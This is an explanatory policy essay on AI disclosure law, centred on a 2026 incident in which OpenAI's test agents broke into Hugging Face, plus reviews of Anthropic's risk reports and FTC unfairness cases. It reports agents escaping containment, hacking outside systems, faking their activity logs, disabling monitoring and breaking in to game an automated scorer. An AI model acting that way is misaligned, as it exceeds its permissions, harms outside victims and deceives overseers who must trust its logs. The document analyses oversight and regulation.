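| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports | The public learned more about the missed warnings |

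Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it to the police without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI got in touch on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that it had found while investigating the break-in to its own network. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realized that the attack had come from its own test.

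In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face itself discovered the attack on its systems, and OpenAI learned only on July 20 that its agents were responsible.

The warning signs became public later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alert of June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and to what the internal team had seen a month before that. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter summary published the same day that they "should have".

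### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators found about 700 agents took part.

Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's customers. The agents copied a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account and a 16-megabyte private archive, both related to a test of hacking ability similar to the one they were taking. They also took rows from other private datasets and put some of them in a public one. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

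The agents also used four accounts on other services and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

The damage is hard to put in dollars. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That figure is not an estimate of the company's losses, but a loss of that size would be only a tenth of what SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

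### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The facts closely match parts of the law's definitions, but nearly every definition also requires a death, an injury or a very large loss.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | What fits the attack | What is missing |
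|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and a person is hurt | Little | Any known theft of such weights, and an injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | A cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
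| Loss of control of a model kills or injures someone | Loss of control | A death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs | Perhaps nothing, depending on how one reads the exemption for tests and the required increase in risk |

Only the last row is in doubt. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the exemption covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's official analysis of the bill. That behavior is deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" about losing control of AI,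 which is at least some evidence of that risk. The state could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion. Snow also testified 16 days before the outside investigators published their report, which described the faked logs.

A later event may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI over the attack in November, noted this report, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The agents were at work inside the company, so the exemption for tests might not apply. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because such reports are confidential.

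Lawmakers chose to leave most near misses out of SB 53's reporting requirements. According to the committee's analysis, one change made to meet opponents' concerns limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Before the governor signed the bill, San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

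That is a reasonable aim, since an office that received a report of every minor breach might miss the serious ones. But a rule that requires a report only after harm has occurred can't help the first victim. If the law's 15-day deadline had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. If it had started with the internal team's observation in late May, the report would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack. Only the earlier report could have helped Hugging Face. An official would still have had to understand it and persuade OpenAI to act, because the office can't order a developer to stop a test.

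### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. On August 21, 2026, a month after announcing its role in the attack, it asked the state to make the law stricter. OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer system. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These would be conduct rules, so OpenAI, which had just disclosed a great deal about its own failure, was arguing that the law should do more than require reports.

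OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the request. One technology executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller rivals might struggle to afford the safeguards, which OpenAI said had caused "great cost and delays" to its own research. The request could also have improved OpenAI's standing with regulators and investors. These possible motives don't make the proposal wrong. The attack came from models in testing, a stage at which SB 53 requires little of developers.

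Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, became more critical of the SB 53 compromise over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that sponsored SB 53, argued that SB 1047's mandatory audits could have started work on preventing such losses of control.

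Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and nobody can know how OpenAI would have behaved under it. One of the bill's best-known requirements, the ability to shut a model down, would probably not have been enough. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and on June 27 its staff decided they didn't need to. An auditor might have helped more by asking beforehand who had to be told about an escaped agent and who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI later found weaknesses in that process and wrote clearer rules.

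California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since the attack, and Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers were still calling for better incident reporting on November 10.

### Whether a warning could have helped Hugging Face

Of the six conditions for disclosure to reduce harm, Hugging Face met the two that most readers fail to meet. It would have read and understood a warning about AI agents, and it had good reason to care. It had even expected something similar, and wrote in its announcement that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting.

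It is less clear whether OpenAI met the first condition, that the firm knows the risk. The company knew its models could hack, because it was testing that ability. Some staff also knew agents had reached the internet. But the people who led the security response in early July did not understand what the agents were doing, so a truthful report from them would have left out the most important facts.

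More importantly, Hugging Face could do little with the information that SB 53 makes public. A safety framework is too general to warn anyone about a particular test. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage, so the prototype needed no release report, and any assessment of its dangers would have gone to the state in confidence. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but a report on the product would not have told Hugging Face that OpenAI was about to test it with reduced safeguards.

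Even if OpenAI had published all of this, including the chance that the agents would escape, Hugging Face could not have gone offline, because its business depends on people uploading and downloading files. It also could not have fixed the flaws before the agents exploited them, because nobody knew about them.

Hugging Face could have improved its general defenses. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A sufficiently alarming report might have prompted that change earlier and limited the damage. But thousands of other companies would have had the same reason to spend money on defense, because none of them could have known which company the agents would attack.

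A private warning could have done more to protect Hugging Face. In May, agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, in one case to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack, and may have discovered the May activity only in its later investigation. If someone had told Hugging Face at the time, it could have cancelled those credentials and looked for other exposed ones. SB 53 does not require a developer to give a possible victim such a warning, and no published framework or release report would have contained it.

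OpenAI, by contrast, had several ways to prevent the attack and had already built some of them. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure what the models could do without them. This is a better explanation for the missing safeguards than for the missing monitoring, because staff can monitor a test without changing its difficulty.

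OpenAI protected the models it sold more carefully than the ones it tested because a company has more reason to worry about harming its customers than outsiders. Indifference to outsiders may not fully explain the attack, though. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, so the company had selfish reasons to be careful and still missed the danger.

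### What voluntary disclosure achieved

Disclosure worked better after the attack, when other people could take specific steps in response. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software. This gave users a way to avoid a risk they could not have seen themselves. The company also warned other companies that safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked its requests for help analyzing the attack, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had instead used a freely available model on its own computers, and it recommended that others prepare one before they need it.

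Security specialists used the information quickly. By July 27, they had a guide to the attack, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a new version of one program the agents had exploited listed eight security flaws credited to OpenAI. Other companies that used the program could then update it.

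At the time of OpenAI's announcement, KQED wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement made it easier or more necessary for them to report these incidents, although they may have had other reasons.

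California's legislature held its hearing within three weeks of the announcement, and Bonta opened an investigation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Fifteen states demanded more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, limited access to investigate. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

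Public attention seems to have changed OpenAI's behavior too. The company paused some training of its latest models and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These changes could protect outsiders who never read about the attack, just as the reports on drinking water protected households. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to make them, since its agents had taken control of part of its research network.

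These are substantial benefits, and SB 53 required almost none of the disclosure that produced them. But calling the disclosure "voluntary" may overstate how much choice OpenAI had. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called the police, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in the evidence. They might well have identified the culprit themselves.

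A company has more freedom to stay silent if the victim does not know who attacked it or does not notice the attack. In a separate incident in May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that the public learned about it months later from Reuters. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report that incident either.

### A few incidents or more than eighty

In a July 28 update to its announcement, OpenAI said it had identified four accounts on outside services that its models had used in the Hugging Face attack, and "a few accounts" that they had used in other evaluations. It said it had found no other incident as severe or as large.

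The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Bonta filed on November 16, gives a much higher number. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

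No court has ruled on these allegations. Both counts could be accurate, because they measure different things. OpenAI's July figure covers outside accounts that its models had used by that date, but an agent could escape its restrictions without reaching anyone else's account. OpenAI may also have found more cases in the following months. Still, a reader of the July update would not have guessed that OpenAI might later acknowledge more than 80 losses of control.

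OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He called OpenAI's response to the attack "extensive and transparent", citing the company's technical report, the independent report and OpenAI's stronger safeguards. He also said that OpenAI had shared information with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

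SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish a list of all 80 or so cases. A list with dates and a sentence on what each agent reached would show how many cases endangered anyone outside the company.

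## Whether AI developers know their risks and report them truthfully

An AI model's risks are harder to know and to report truthfully than a weedkiller's. A developer may not know enough about its own models to warn anyone, as OpenAI's confusion before the Hugging Face attack suggests.

### What a label on a model would have to state

A pesticide label can state how much active ingredient the product contains, and any competent laboratory can check the figure. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the result of an evaluation, in which the developer gives the model tasks and records what it does. But the result depends on the model's instructions, which software tools it can use and how long it may work, so the developer can report only what the model did under the conditions tested.

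A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because a model that fails may still succeed with better instructions or more computing time. An evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, while people at risk would want an upper bound. The difference can be large. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI let some models in the hacking test do far more written reasoning than its products allow. A developer that tested its models only as customers use them might have found them much less capable.

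Tests also become less informative once a model solves nearly every task in them, because the developer learns only the minimum the model can do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but less confidently than before.

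Predicting how a model will behave is harder still. Suppose a model does something destructive once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of showing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would commit about 100 destructive acts daily. This comparison assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities. Developers also publish scores on tests of whether a model does what they intend, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests.

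A failed safety test is more informative than a passed one. A model that helps design a dangerous virus in a test can probably help an attacker do the same, whereas a pass may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Requiring developers to publish specific failures would therefore give readers more reliable information than requiring a summary of why the developer thinks its model is safe.

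Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards, which should be easier to check. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that protect against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so even an honest report during those months would have been wrong. Anthropic had to raise its past assessment of the risk, though only to "low".

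### Promises that are hard to break

SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, but several had already done so voluntarily. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks the month before the law took effect. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

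Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The graders also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| What the framework should cover | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring and judging risks | 17% | 39% |
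| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, taken from an earlier paper whose lead author was also one of the graders. Scoring also involved judgment, and the graders assessed companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. These caveats do less to excuse the results in the last column, because at least one competitor had already made each commitment it covers.

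For SB 53, the wording of the frameworks matters more than their scores. The law can punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, but many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had failed to consider something. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for dangers nobody had yet identified. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons for material changes, which should at least make weakened commitments easier to notice.

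Anthropic, the company with the highest score, has also faced this criticism. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that its "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main safety policy, contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and summarizes his defense as a need for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science is changing, but the Hugging Face attack came from models that a developer was testing internally, where outsiders have the least chance of discovering a problem.

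SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but does not specify what facts the summaries must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list. If developers will not answer every question on it, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

- what worrying behavior the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
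- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of models on sale
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the system that trains new models a human expert reviews, and how

Under the proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The last question is the most useful for a regulator because the answer is a number the state could track. If it fell from 80 percent to 20 percent in a year, officials would have reason to ask why.

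Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could not easily verify developers' answers without access to the models. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them. That seems optimistic for summaries that go to the state in confidence. They also acknowledge that a company may avoid examining its own practices too closely if it would have to disclose what it found. Under the 1976 law, chemical companies had the same reason not to test their products. A disclosure rule that discourages testing undermines the first condition, that developers know their risks.

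### The gaps in data disclosure

A developer should find it easier to report what data it used to train a model than what the model might do, since it chose or collected the data. But even for training data, Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between the promise of disclosure laws and their results.

They call the first the specification gap, meaning that a law can require developers to disclose facts that do not serve its purpose. Someone worried about a biased model might want to know whether its training data represent the whole population. But a developer can correct for unbalanced data by giving some examples more weight, or can train a biased model on balanced data, so a description of the data would be weak evidence of whether the model is biased. Shen and colleagues raise a similar problem with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much developers disclose.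 Ten of its indicators concern data, but it is unclear how a better result on each would protect anyone.

An enforcement gap exists when no one makes companies do what the law requires. California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data but does not name an agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to use a general consumer law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A truthful summary could help a copyright owner bring a much more expensive lawsuit. A developer may therefore find it cheaper to break the disclosure law than to obey it.

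Food labels show that enforcement can be weak even when a laboratory can measure the facts. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both abandoned random sampling. Competitors sometimes sue instead, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over a drink that Coca-Cola advertised as containing pomegranate. An AI company that had never seen a rival's training data would find it much harder to show that the rival had misdescribed it.

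An accurate disclosure may also change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. A writer may learn that a developer trained a model on her novel, but if the courts decide that copyright law allows this, the information will not protect her. She also needs a right to refuse or to receive payment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes much more about its risks than SB 53 requires in a release report. Its August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers some of the company's failures, including a case in which agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing much that it did not have to, provided that it had not left out the worst.

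METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could check part of that. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They worked from the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public.

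Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. Safety that rests on limited abilities is fragile, since Anthropic is working to make each new model more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

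A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method behind it usually misses high risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's assessment would give a result of "low" 95 percent of the time if the risk were low and 80 percent of the time if it were high. A reader who initially thought low and high risk equally likely would, after seeing that result, put the chance of low risk at only about 54 percent (0.95 ÷ 1.75).

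The withheld material included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would have been too confident in one of the main safeguards, even if every sentence they read was true.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a veto can distort the public record even if companies rarely use it, because the public might never learn that a blocked review existed.

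Outside review can also correct a company's claims. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. A reader without access to the internal evidence would have had much weaker grounds to demand the change.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup affects outsiders because faster research leaves less time to understand one model before the next arrives. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework once a year, so if progress doubles in speed, the models will change twice as much between reviews.

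METR's work was far more extensive than the October review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It accepted no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

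METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

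Readers can do little to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it was and was not free to discuss. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would help to have more people examine it.

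Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research also differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company acknowledged a significant speed-up in its public August report but put it at less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

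In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false on that evidence, but it suggested a comfortable margin that the private figures did not support. When it matters whether a model has crossed a threshold, a truthful report can still mislead by leaving out how close the model is to it.

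Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could help every competitor do the same and leave everyone with less time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues add that rivals might race harder if they saw a developer shift more of its computing power to internal research, and that attackers could use a detailed description of safeguards to get around them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also acknowledges a commercial motive, since some of the information is valuable to the business.

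Cotra, who works at METR, argues instead for publishing detailed safety information. Competitors can't easily share it in private, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but don't profit from faster progress, can't contribute much without seeing the evidence. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If METR reported only its verdicts, nobody could tell whether it had investigated well or had been too friendly to the company.

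Both arguments can be right about different information. Anthropic has a good reason to hide how it achieved a speed-up, but a weaker one to hide how large the speed-up was or how close the company came to its own threshold. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing sensitive facts after a delay or as rounded summaries. The risk of helping competitors is also a weak reason not to show the full evidence to a government office that can keep it secret. Anthropic benefits from both kinds of secrecy, yet it currently decides what METR may publish.

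Evaluators have worked with fewer redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act against their developers. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The pilot covered a different subject, and research speed may be unusually sensitive, but evaluators can get access without as much secrecy as there was in November.

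### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR staff members, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to investigate. They spent a total of six days on its premises. According to METR (2026), OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August to answer questions about how it had chosen the data and to give them a more complete set of transcripts. Without the return visits, they would have had to rely on a selection in which they had already noticed gaps.

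OpenAI asked the investigators to concentrate on July 7 to 13. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report, they did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. They took no payment from OpenAI. Apart from redactions marked in the text, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

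Within those limits, the investigation was valuable because it corrected the usual explanation of the attack. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. These showed that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring system worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Most news reports had said that they were looking for the test answers, but hiding those more carefully would not have removed the motive.

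But the account of what happened before and after the attack comes mostly from OpenAI. The public has no comparable independent finding on why staff let the tests continue after the June alert, or on whether the new safeguards are good enough. Those questions are mostly about the company's conduct, which matters to potential victims at least as much as the agents' behavior does. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

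### What an auditor can check

Outside checks are about to become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

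Anthropic has already begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared such teams to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

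The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for writing a critical report. METR has nevertheless publicly criticized Anthropic's reports several times this year, so its social ties have not kept it silent. Capacity may be the more immediate problem, because METR took eleven weeks to study one question at one company.

California legislators have also considered who should check AI companies. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Rules like these can make auditors more trustworthy, but even honest auditors need standards to check models against.

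An auditor can check facts without a legal standard for safety. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to apply "appropriate" safeguards. The auditor can find out whether the developer ran the test, whether it reported the result accurately and whether the safeguards were switched on. But without a legal standard, the auditor has no basis for ruling that the safeguards were inappropriate.

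The audit becomes much stronger if the company commits in its framework not to release a model that lets more than 5 percent of novices complete a specified dangerous task. The auditor can then examine how the company chose the novices, repeat the test and fail the model if the result is 8 percent. Under the state laws, the developer still decides what percentage is acceptable. A developer that wanted an easy audit could choose 20 percent, or promise only to take the result into account.

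Cotra thinks it is too early to prioritize verifying companies' claims. In her view, their claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk yet. She would have outside investigators focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do, so that governments and companies can later write standards worth auditing. Her argument is a good reason not to treat a clean audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to postpone audits of simple facts, such as whether monitoring was on.

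Investigators can already gather evidence without an agreed standard by trying to break a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix them, but METR could not require it to.

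## Suing over safety claims, and the limits of compelled speech

A court can order changes that an outside evaluator can only recommend. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing, mainly under a consumer law that long predates AI agents. Under consumer law, a company that breaks a published safety promise may have misled people, and it may have treated them unfairly even if it promised nothing. Outsiders usually have more to gain from an unfairness claim.

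### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and most states have a similar law. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a developer falsely announces that staff monitor every test, the FTC can treat the announcement as deceptive even if no law required the monitoring.

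A company can obey a rule against false safety claims by keeping its promise or by no longer making it. The FDA faced the same weakness in the law in 1937, when it could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

An unfair practice need not involve a false statement. Under section 45(n) of title 15 of the US Code, the FTC must show three things:

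1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC first set out this test to calm its critics. In the 1970s it had read "unfair" broadly and proposed restricting television advertising to young children, and Congress threatened to limit its powers. In December 1980 the commissioners wrote to two senators with a narrower definition. Congress put the test's three parts into law in 1994 and barred the agency from relying mainly on its own view of public policy.

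The second part separates risks that people can avoid once warned from risks that they can't. In 1984 the FTC ruled against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel over a driver who opened the fuel cap. The company had known this for years. The FTC decided that its silence was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had made no claim about the danger. Drivers could not avoid a danger they had never heard of, but a clear warning would have let them wait for the engine to cool. A warning does much less for someone who has no way to avoid the risk.

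### Victims who were never customers

The FTC's early data-security cases were about broken promises. Eli Lilly, a drug company, ran an email reminder service for people taking the antidepressant Prozac, and in 2001 it sent them a message that revealed all 669 addresses. The FTC based its case on the company's promise of privacy. In 2005 the agency brought a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain, without alleging any false promise. It argued that the chain's poor protection of customers' card details was unfair in itself.

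A federal appeals court approved this use of the FTC's unfairness authority in 2015. According to the FTC, hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times and stolen card details from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham's privacy policy had promised good security, so the agency could sue for deception as well as unfairness. The promise made the injury harder to avoid, since a guest who believed the policy had no reason to stay elsewhere.

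Wyndham's guests had chosen the hotel, but the law does not require "consumers" to have bought anything from the company, and courts have allowed cases on behalf of people who had not. The clearest example is *FTC v. Neovi*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2010. Neovi ran Qchex, a website that created and delivered checks for its users. It did little to confirm that a user controlled the bank account on the check, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The site produced more than $400 million of checks from user accounts that it later froze for fraud. Many of the victims had never heard of Qchex, so they could not have avoided it. The court held Neovi responsible even though other people had committed the fraud.

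*Neovi* is a useful precedent for AI misuse. A developer whose model helps strangers steal from people who never used it resembles Qchex, particularly if the developer knows how often this happens. But Qchex itself made and delivered the checks, and a developer may be further from the theft. Defendants can also point out that the 1980 statement was mainly concerned with practices that interfere with consumers' choices, and a bystander has no choice for the company to interfere with. Still, it would be odd to protect bystanders less for that reason, and *Neovi* suggests that courts won't.

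An unfairness case can still fail if the regulator's order is too vague. LabMD, a medical laboratory, left a file with data on 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network. Doctors had sent the lab their patients' samples, and many of the patients did not know it existed. The FTC ordered LabMD to run a "reasonable" security program, but in 2018 another appeals court threw out the order because it did not say specifically enough what the company had to do or stop doing. A regulator that wants to control conduct through unfairness cases eventually has to write the standard that the law left out.

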